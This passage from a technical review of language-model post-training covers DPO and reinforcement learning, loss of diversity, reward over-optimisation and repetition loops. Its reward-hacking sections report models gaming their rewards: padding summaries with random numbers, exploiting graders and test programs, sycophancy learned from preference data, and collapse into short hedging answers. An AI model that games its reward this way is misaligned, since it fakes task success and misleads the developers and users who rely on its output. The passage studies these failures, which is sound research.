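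Losing varied correct answers also weakens majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer is used. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy for every model, because the most frequent answer was often a misconception.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

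Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about pass@k with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, testing both on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

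The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved. The researchers also checked the written reasoning for the hardest mathematics problems by hand. For most of the problems solved, they found at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' lead.

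They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO themselves, without a KL penalty. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Training steps | Training problems | New problems, same source | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

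After 150 steps, accuracy on new problems had more than doubled and pass@256 had hardly changed. Three other algorithms (PPO, Reinforce++ and RLOO, which is similar to GRPO) scored slightly above the base model in pass@256 on those problems. The narrowing came between steps 150 and 450, when pass@1 on new problems rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. A developer who stopped at step 150 would therefore have had most of the accuracy gain with little of the loss in pass@256.

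When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell sharply. Like the result from Kirk and colleagues, this is evidence against relying on the penalty to preserve diversity, although it comes from a single, very small coefficient. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap between the two models.

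*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a similar decline on the training problems themselves. Counting every problem solved at any point during reinforcement learning, the model being trained eventually had solved fewer problems than the untrained model did with the same number of responses. The trained model also gave fewer different answers to problems it had never solved. It had never earned a reward on those problems, so the narrowing must have spread from other problems through the shared network.

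*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit reported by Yue and colleagues comes from a common training method and is not inherent in reinforcement learning. It accepts that this method often fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve, because the model gets no learning signal from problems on which every sampled response is wrong. It proposes a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems. A model that first learns easier versions may start to solve some of the hard problems and can then learn from those successes.

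The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions, and took this as evidence that training had added nothing new, but they tested only two problems. A language model also gives every text some probability, so with enough attempts it could solve any problem, as the researchers acknowledge. A developer who can run only ten attempts gains a great deal if training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten, even if the base model could already produce it. The best comparison for that developer is pass@k with k set to the number of attempts they can run.

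### Preferences for familiar text

Narrow output can also come from the preferences themselves. People may favour familiar-sounding text even when it is no better, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias. A simple way to represent it is to add a bonus to the reward that grows with a response's probability under the reference model:

r(y) = quality(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here α sets the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

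π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( quality(y)/β ) / Z

With no bias, the exponent on the reference probability is 1, and two equally good answers keep their original odds of 9 to 1. If the bias α and the KL penalty β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 81 to 1. If β is reduced to 0.05, the exponent is 3 and the odds become 729 to 1. With the same bias, a weaker penalty therefore makes the loss of diversity worse.

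Typicality bias would affect both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences, since both learn from the same labels. Replacing DPO with PPO would therefore not remove it. A developer could instead ask raters to compare equally familiar answers, or allow them to record a tie. Typicality bias cannot explain the falling pass@k in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, because the reward there came from a rule that checks mathematical answers, not from human preferences.

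### Other divergences

Reverse KL is only one way to measure change from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected the alternatives as a way to stop pass@k from falling in reinforcement learning. The main candidates belong to a family called f-divergences. For each response, these depend on the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) through a function f, and the penalty is

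β · sum over responses of π_ref(y) · f(u)

At the optimum, every response with nonzero probability satisfies r(y) = β · f′(u) + c, where f′ is the derivative of f and c is a constant. For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u plus a constant, which gives the familiar formula. For forward KL, it is −1/u. For chi-squared divergence, defined here as the mean of u under the policy, minus 1, it is 2u.

The table applies this to the earlier examples. The first two columns are for a prompt with only two possible answers, which are equally likely before training and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The last column is for the two correct answers with equal rewards.

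| Penalty | Unequal rewards, β = 0.05 | Unequal rewards, β = 0.01 | Equal rewards, any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 7.4 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Forward KL | 4.2 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Chi-squared | 3 to 1 | second answer disappears | 9 to 1 |

With β at 0.01, forward KL keeps the slightly worse answer in about 5% of responses, and the average reward falls by only about 0.005. But no f-divergence changes the odds between equally rewarded answers, because u depends only on the reward. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, GX-Chen and colleagues found that forward KL alone also failed to solve the problem. Tang and Munos showed that some GRPO programs already use forward KL unintentionally, so deliberately switching to it would help those runs little.

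Forward KL may help more to prevent forgetting than to maintain balance. It is an average over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling from that model. If a sample contains a rare but correct solution, the penalty directly counteracts forgetting it, even when the policy no longer produces it. However, forward KL protects less against reward errors. In an earlier example, it allowed a wrongly rewarded nonsense response to dominate the policy's output.

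f-DPO allows the same change in DPO by replacing the logarithm in the implicit reward with f′, so the forward KL version uses −β · π_ref(y)/π(y). When 60% of people prefer the first of two equally likely answers, forward KL with β at 0.1 gives optimal odds of about 8 to 1 instead of 58 to 1, and the second answer keeps 11% of the probability. This assumes that there are no other answers and that the labels reflect the true 60 to 40 split. With a single label per pair, the loss would still push the losing answer towards zero.

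### Diversity in the reward and the preference pairs

To change the odds between equally good answers, a developer has to change the rewards or the pairs. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Among the sampled responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, it takes the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every other good response y then receives the reward

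r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

With β at 0.05, the correct answer with probability 0.01 receives a bonus of 0.05 · log 9, or 0.11, over the one with probability 0.09. At the optimum, the two answers are equally likely. In the task with two numbers, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the correct format.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. A different reward model measured quality.

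| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL had the highest quality and the most distinct answers, but its lead over GRPO on each measure was slightly less than two standard errors. Variety of meaning fell below its original level under every method, including MARA. MARA is designed to make all responses above the reward threshold equally likely, so odd responses that are overrated become as likely as good ones. It therefore needs a reliable reward more than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

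*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a trained classifier to group responses by meaning, and strengthens the updates for responses that are both good and unusual. It reports better quality and preserved diversity in instruction following, creative writing and mathematics. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) adds a diversity objective to PPO or GRPO, and criticises a DPO variant that weights its loss by the average distance between responses. Such an average can favour a few repeated responses over many different ones. For 16 responses on a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance is 0.53 if eight are identical at each end, but only 0.38 if all 16 are spread evenly.

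Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how it selects preference pairs. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then takes an unusual response with a high score as the chosen one and a common response with a low score as the rejected one. In the example where the correct answers have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, it would choose the rarer correct answer over a common wrong one.

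If each answer had its own parameter and the wrong answers behaved as a single response, raising the rare correct answer's parameter by 2 and lowering the wrong one's by 2 would increase accuracy from 10% to 57% and narrow the odds between the correct answers from 9:1 to 1.2:1. Doubling both changes would overshoot, making the formerly rare answer six times as common as the other correct answer. Sampling new responses during training would prevent this, because the selection would stop favouring an answer once it became common. With a fixed set of pairs, the developer has to stop training before the odds overshoot.

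The quality threshold also matters. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a paraphrasing model with DPO and marks the most distant paraphrase as the chosen one. This increases variety directly, but the most distant paraphrase may also have changed the meaning. For agents, *Direct Diversity Optimization* instead uses the recorded outcome of each attempt. It compares different actions taken from the same point in a task and retains several that led to success, so the model does not have to learn to prefer one successful route over another.

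## Reward hacking with and without a reward model

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer intended, covers three problems. The reward function may contain a loophole, a learned reward model may misjudge unfamiliar responses, or the preference data may favour a feature, such as length, that has little to do with quality. DPO trains no reward model and scores no new responses, so it might seem that only faults in the preference data can affect it.

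### Loopholes, over-optimisation and spurious features

A loophole is an error in the reward itself. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward depended only on how far a response's length was from 20 characters, and the KL penalty had a β of 0.001. Within the first 1% of the training data, the model was filling every response with random numbers up to the 256-token limit.

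A response of 256 characters scores −236, far below the maximum of 0. But 256 tokens of ordinary prose contain about a thousand characters and would score near −1,000, so numbers probably scored better than long prose answers. Once all eight responses in a group received the same score, only the KL penalty still affected GRPO's updates. It brought the measured divergence down to about 0.05, but the reward stayed flat.

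Rewards that check an answer can also have loopholes. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes models that exploit graders, test programs and tools instead of solving the task.

Over-optimisation can happen without such a design mistake. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and is less reliable elsewhere, so training a policy against it favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can keep improving its reward on new prompts while users become less satisfied.

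A spurious feature is one that the labels favour but the developer does not care about. For example, OLMo-3-7B learned sycophancy during DPO from pairs that favoured a more sycophantic model's responses. Because this error is in the data, both a model trained with DPO and a reward model can learn it.

The problems can also combine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning had used a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward model outweighed the main rewards. The update did well in offline tests and comparisons by users. Expert testers thought the model felt wrong, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

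### The true reward rises and then falls

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward as well as the one used in training. Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO and scored the policies' responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

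The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The score peaks when log d is a/b − 1. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the policy is back to its original quality at 55. With b at 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats. In the experiments, a was almost the same for all sizes of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the size increased. Larger reward models therefore tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

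Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers so long that adding more no longer helps, but the proxy still rewards the extra length. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score and never falls.

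KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, reached the same scores as PPO with far less KL divergence. Even when n is 1,000, its divergence is only about 5.9 nats. Two methods with the same divergence may therefore be at different stages of optimisation.

The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, because it treats the gold model's score as the truth. Lambert describes a version by Anthropic that used real preference data. Anthropic's researchers split the data in half, trained a 52B preference model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of the two models. A growing gap between the two models' scores shows that the policy is exploiting faults specific to the model it was trained against. The gap would not reveal a bias present in both halves of the data,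 such as a preference for long answers.

### DPO declines too

DPO never asks a scoring procedure to grade new responses, so the policy cannot find a grader's loopholes by trial and error. In this narrow sense, DPO cannot hack a reward. But it fits an implicit reward to the preference pairs, and this reward can also be wrong about unfamiliar responses. On the policy's own responses, its average is

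average of β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

At a fixed β, this average implicit reward rises whenever the policy drifts further from the reference model, whether or not its responses improve. If it rose while quality fell, the curves would resemble those for reinforcement learning, but the rise would follow from how the implicit reward is defined. A better test for DPO is whether independent ratings of quality fall as the KL divergence grows.

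Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran this test with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss reaches zero at a fixed margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β to allow different amounts of drift. During and after a single pass through the training data, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own summaries.

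With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint did best after a quarter of the data (about 180 updates with batches of 128 pairs), then got worse as they drifted further from the reference model. The learning rate reached its full value only at update 150. Each pair appeared just once in a run, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

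The 1B model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. This fits the theory that IPO, unlike DPO, discourages margins beyond a fixed target. Gemma2-2B showed similar declines when trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers.

The formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence did about equally well, so the formula's fit is not strong evidence that both methods follow the same law.

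A developer would not have noticed the decline from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the loss does not fully determine the probabilities of answers outside the data, as in the example with three answers. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three methods moved much of the probability to sequences absent from training, though the results varied widely between runs.

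The paper's appendix suggests a further mechanism. A language model's probabilities can be read as estimates of future reward, so the value of a half-written response depends on the values of every possible next token, including those absent from the data. With a small β, that value is close to the highest of these estimates, so one overrated token can raise the estimated value of everything before it. This would explain why a weak constraint is risky even without an external reward model, but the paper does not test it directly.

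These experiments show that DPO can over-optimise. They include no reinforcement learning runs, so they do not show whether DPO is more or less vulnerable to this than KL-anchored reinforcement learning. They also use GPT-4 in place of human judges, and its biases may affect where the curves peak.

### Later work on the curves

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the decline under DPO as the same general problem as over-optimisation of a reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less with each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula adds b · d · log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This prediction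 holds if a and b stay the same and distances add up across rounds.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the average reward at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective rises by exactly β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. In the three-answer example, β is 0.5 and the two divergences are 0.45 and 0.47, so the formula gives a gain of 0.46, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.30 to 0.76.

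The paper says the formula refutes the earlier belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. But the formula gives roughly the same growth for small changes, so the two differ mainly for larger ones. The paper also shows that when the reward is only a proxy, the result moves further from the ideal as the reward error grows and the KL penalty weakens. It proves that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking.

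The best KL limit should depend on the quality of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the limit should change with the number of comparisons used to train that model. A limit that is safe for a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons may be much too loose for one trained on 2,000, so copying β from another project is risky.

### What a KL penalty can do

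A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not distinguish improvements from other changes. Gao and colleagues used no explicit penalty in most of their runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

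The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested only one size of policy and one size of reward model. Stopping at the right distance is still useful, provided the developer has an independent measure of quality to show where the curve turns.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The average KL divergence can stay small even if the policy occasionally produces a terrible response with an enormous reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when the KL penalty fails to prevent this. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme overestimates are then rare, but still likely enough that the penalty does not rule them out.

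Suppose a policy usually behaves like the reference model but produces responses with an error above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. If the reference model produces such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

(10/t) · log( (10/t) / q )

The table compares a heavy tail, where q is 1/t³, with a lighter one, where q is exp(−t).

| Error threshold, t | Share of extreme responses | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the lighter tail |
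|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward error is heavy-tailed, the policy can obtain the same gain in reward with almost no KL divergence by making its overrated responses rarer and more extreme. Nearly all of its other responses are no better or worse than before. Its reward can therefore be arbitrarily high with no improvement in true quality. A larger β does not prevent this, because there is hardly any divergence to penalise.

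With light-tailed errors, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as β is reduced if, in addition, the errors are independent of quality and quality has a light tail and no upper limit. Under independence, the factor exp(U/β) in the optimum splits into exp(V/β) for quality and exp(X/β) for error. Training therefore raises true quality as it would without any error, though it also raises the error. The average of exp(U/β) must also be finite, so for very small β the tails have to fall faster than an exponential.

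A reward model's errors can average zero at every level of quality and have light tails without being independent of quality. For example, the model might judge very good and very bad responses accurately but make large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores would then mostly go to overrated middling responses, and strong optimisation would select those. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

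The evidence on tails comes from two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. Using the best example in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it does not rule out errors that would raise the reward more for the same divergence.

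The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them, since reinforcement learning would first have to sample one of the extreme responses. A bounded reward, such as one that is always 0 or 1, prevents this failure but can still contain loopholes. Clipping the reward can also create new errors when extreme outcomes matter. For example, if a moderate loss and a ruinous one receive the same clipped reward, training would not teach a trading model to prefer the moderate loss.

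### A collapse into short answers

In the GRPO study of sycophancy by Mohsin and colleagues, the reward, the KL anchor and response length interacted during training. In their first version, the reward rose but soon became unstable, and the KL divergence from the reference model climbed to 0.74 as the policy drifted into the short, hedging answers described earlier.

The reward encouraged such vague answers. One part of it was 1 minus the estimated probability that the response contradicted the model's answer to the same question without pressure. A vague sentence contradicts almost nothing, so it scores well on this part. Other parts rewarded agreement with the evidence and penalised hedging, but evidently not enough to prevent the collapse.

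Mohsin and colleagues say that the policy learned to give very short answers, which receive low but equal scores and so reduce GRPO's advantages to zero. This explains why learning stopped, but not why the policy moved towards short answers. Advantages within a group always average zero, so the policy gains nothing from equal scores. More likely, short answers at first scored better than many longer ones, and the differences vanished once all the answers were short.

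To stop the collapse, the researchers gave no reward to responses under 60 words. They also added an SFT stage on answers the model had given without pressure, and set β to 0.2 because lower values led to collapse.

The length floor has the most direct support. In the second version, which introduced the floor, the reward was more stable and the KL divergence stayed close to zero. The final version was also stable, and its reward rose the most. The two final models with reported figures averaged 271 and 284 tokens per response, with KL divergences of 0.004 and 0.003, respectively.

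In a separate test, removing only the SFT stage raised the measured shift under pressure from 0.031 to 0.118 and made the model distinguish less clearly between opposing evidence. The SFT stage therefore improved the result, but the paper does not report whether removing it brought back the short answers.

The anchor was among the changes, but its separate contribution is unknown because the paper reports no comparison in which only β differs. The paper also gives the same KL value of 0.74 for the collapse without a length floor and the collapse at low β, so these may be the same run. The floor addresses the cause more directly, since it removes the reward for short answers, while a stronger anchor increases the penalty for moving towards them.

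### Length and other spurious features

Length is the best-known spurious feature in preference data. As with the 60 to 40 split in the section on diversity, a mild preference for the longer of two equally good answers can lead the policy to produce long answers much more often. This happens with both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model that fits the preferences exactly, so switching methods does not correct it.

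Park and colleagues (2024) found that responses become steadily longer during DPO while the win rate stops improving. Rafailov and colleagues tested Park's remedy, a length correction in the training objective, on the 2.8B Pythia model. The correction changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO can over-optimise.

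They also measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward could be explained by length alone. The share was higher in smaller models, especially the 1B model, and under tighter limits on drift from the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features first. A large β may therefore reduce the total change without reducing the proportion that comes from length.

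Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues mention policies that wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Lambert calls length the easiest feature to over-optimise, because users often see longer answers as more thorough and trustworthy. Length also affects evaluation. In 2024, a 7B model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but the result did not hold up in real use. The benchmark's developers later added a correction for length. A DPO model scored without this correction could appear to improve because both the training data and the judge favour long answers.

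Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing every effect of length would be a mistake. A developer can collect preference pairs in which the better answer is often the shorter one, and can check quality among answers of similar length.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested other spurious features in mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. They trained models with SFT, DPO and KTO on synthetic data with either 10% or 90% spurious correlation. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on complex tasks that required a lot of context.

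No method was best on every task, so a developer cannot assume that showing a model rejected responses will teach it to ignore a spurious feature. If most rejected responses lack the feature, the contrast may teach the model to rely on it. The study used synthetic tasks and did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show how the same faults in real preference data would affect KL-anchored training.

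### Does cautious DPO make later reward hacking worse?

Developers often apply reinforcement learning after DPO. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that keeping the DPO model close to its reference is an unsafe preparation for this stage, although the policy might be expected to start among responses that the reward model can judge. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each resulting model with reinforcement learning on questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The reward was the average score from three Qwen3-1.7B reward models trained on general preference data.

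The researchers defined reward hacking as the gap between the proxy reward and GSM8K accuracy, each divided by its value at the start of reinforcement learning. They added up only the positive gaps over the run.

| β in DPO | Total positive gap | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The total was almost five times as large at the highest β as at the lowest. The paper reports no repeated runs, although its own protocol recommends at least three random seeds. It also describes the perfect ordering of the three results as statistically significant, but three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. All three values of β are well above the 0.1 common in DPO, so even the least constrained model was fairly constrained by ordinary standards.

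Changing β altered both the DPO stage and the later reinforcement learning, where the coefficient of the KL penalty was proportional to β. Any difference between the runs could therefore come from the DPO model, the later penalty or both. Using the same penalty for all three models would have separated these causes.

The measure of hacking is also unreliable. The gap was negative for most of each run. Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean that the proxy overestimated performance, but by their definition a negative gap means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy, relative to their starting values.

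At the lowest β, the gap fell as far as −3 million, probably because the model answered no questions correctly in the first measurement. The formula then divides later accuracy by a constant of about 0.0000001, so an ordinary accuracy of 36% becomes about 3 million. Since the total ignores negative gaps, this would make the run with the lowest β look almost free of hacking. The paper does not give the GSM8K accuracies needed for a direct comparison.

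The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, which moves it away from the reward models' training data and creates errors to exploit. But the three DPO models had almost the same entropy, a measure of how random their output is, at 0.81 to 0.82. The mathematical argument in the appendix is meant to prove that entropy falls as β rises, but it concludes the opposite. Responses from the model with the highest β were also closer to the reward models' training data than those from the model with the lowest (a distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175). Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this result but still conclude that a high β moves responses away from that data.

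Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, so cautious DPO may still make later training less safe. Testing this would require several runs at each β, the same KL penalty in every reinforcement learning stage, and a comparison of actual accuracies at equal proxy reward.

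## Degenerate repetition

Degenerate repetition is output that repeats words, sentences or actions without making progress. A model may write one token hundreds of times, or restart its reasoning with the same sentence until it reaches its output limit. An agent may keep making the same tool call and getting the same result. This differs from the loss of diversity described above, which concerns similarity between separate responses. Either can occur without the other, since a model's 16 answers to a prompt could each repeat a different phrase, or could all be the same short, fluent text.

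### Measuring repetition

Most measures count n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, measures repetition as the share of a response's tokens that belong to repeated 3-grams. If each word is a token, six of the seven tokens in "go left then go left then stop" belong to a repeated 3-gram, a share of 86%. Counting short n-grams also picks up harmless repetition, since a mathematical solution may need the same expression many times.

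Other tests are stricter. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times. The detector in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) flags passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. A simpler measure is the share of responses that reach the length limit, but long, useful solutions reach it too.

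*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's step as looping if it repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. The loop rate is the share of tasks with at least one looping step, so an agent with a loop rate of 57% may be looping in a much smaller share of its steps.

Loop rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest, and looping largely disappeared at high sampling temperatures. Comparisons of loop rates before and after training therefore need to use the same prompts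 and temperature. These loops arose from imitating another model, so neither DPO nor reinforcement learning is necessary to produce them.

### The squeezing effect

DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and chosen responses often lose probability too (likelihood displacement). Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where that probability can go. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to give probabilities. A gradient step of size 1 against a rejected token changes the logits as follows:

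new logit = old logit + π(token) − (1 for the rejected token, 0 for the others)

Suppose there are four possible tokens, and training pushes down D, which is already very unlikely.

| Token | Probability before | First change in logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 | 0.949 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
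| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

A gained 0.103 in the first step, nearly all of it from B and C, because D's probability was only 0.01. The step raises each remaining logit in proportion to the token's probability, so the most likely token gets the largest increase. The exponentiated values then sum to 1.756 times their old total, so after normalisation only a token whose probability was above log 1.756, or 0.56, gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

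Penalising a likely token has the opposite effect. The same step against A gives probabilities of 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012, so every other token becomes more likely. Squeezing is therefore most serious when the rejected response is unlikely under the policy, as it often is when a person or another model wrote it.

DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, which can weaken the effect. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is identical, so the terms that depend on π cancel and only the logits of the two competing tokens change. After that token, the contexts differ and the terms no longer cancel exactly. DPO's weight on a pair also shrinks as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that the weight often does not shrink enough for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already distinguish from the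 chosen ones.

Repeated squeezing could produce loops. Suppose that A continues a phrase the model has already written, and that the same choice recurs after each repetition. If training raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.949, the chance of ten more repetitions rises from 3% to 59%. Real loops are even harder to leave, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Greedy decoding would choose A both before and after training, but squeezing makes sampled output more like greedy output, which is the most prone to looping.

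### Evidence for squeezing in DPO

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, of paraphrases, and of other text. Almost all of these probabilities fell during DPO.

The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the chosen response up to that point. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90.

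This is good evidence that DPO can concentrate probability on tokens the model already favours. It does not measure repetition, because the sequence follows the chosen response and the model did not generate it freely. Ren and Sutherland offer the link to repeated phrases as a possible explanation. Eight passes is also a long run for DPO.

They propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, to make the rejected ones less unlikely. The sequence of most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 60%. Before DPO, both had slightly preferred the baseline. These figures again concern answer quality, not the frequency of loops.

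### Formatting tokens in Llama 3

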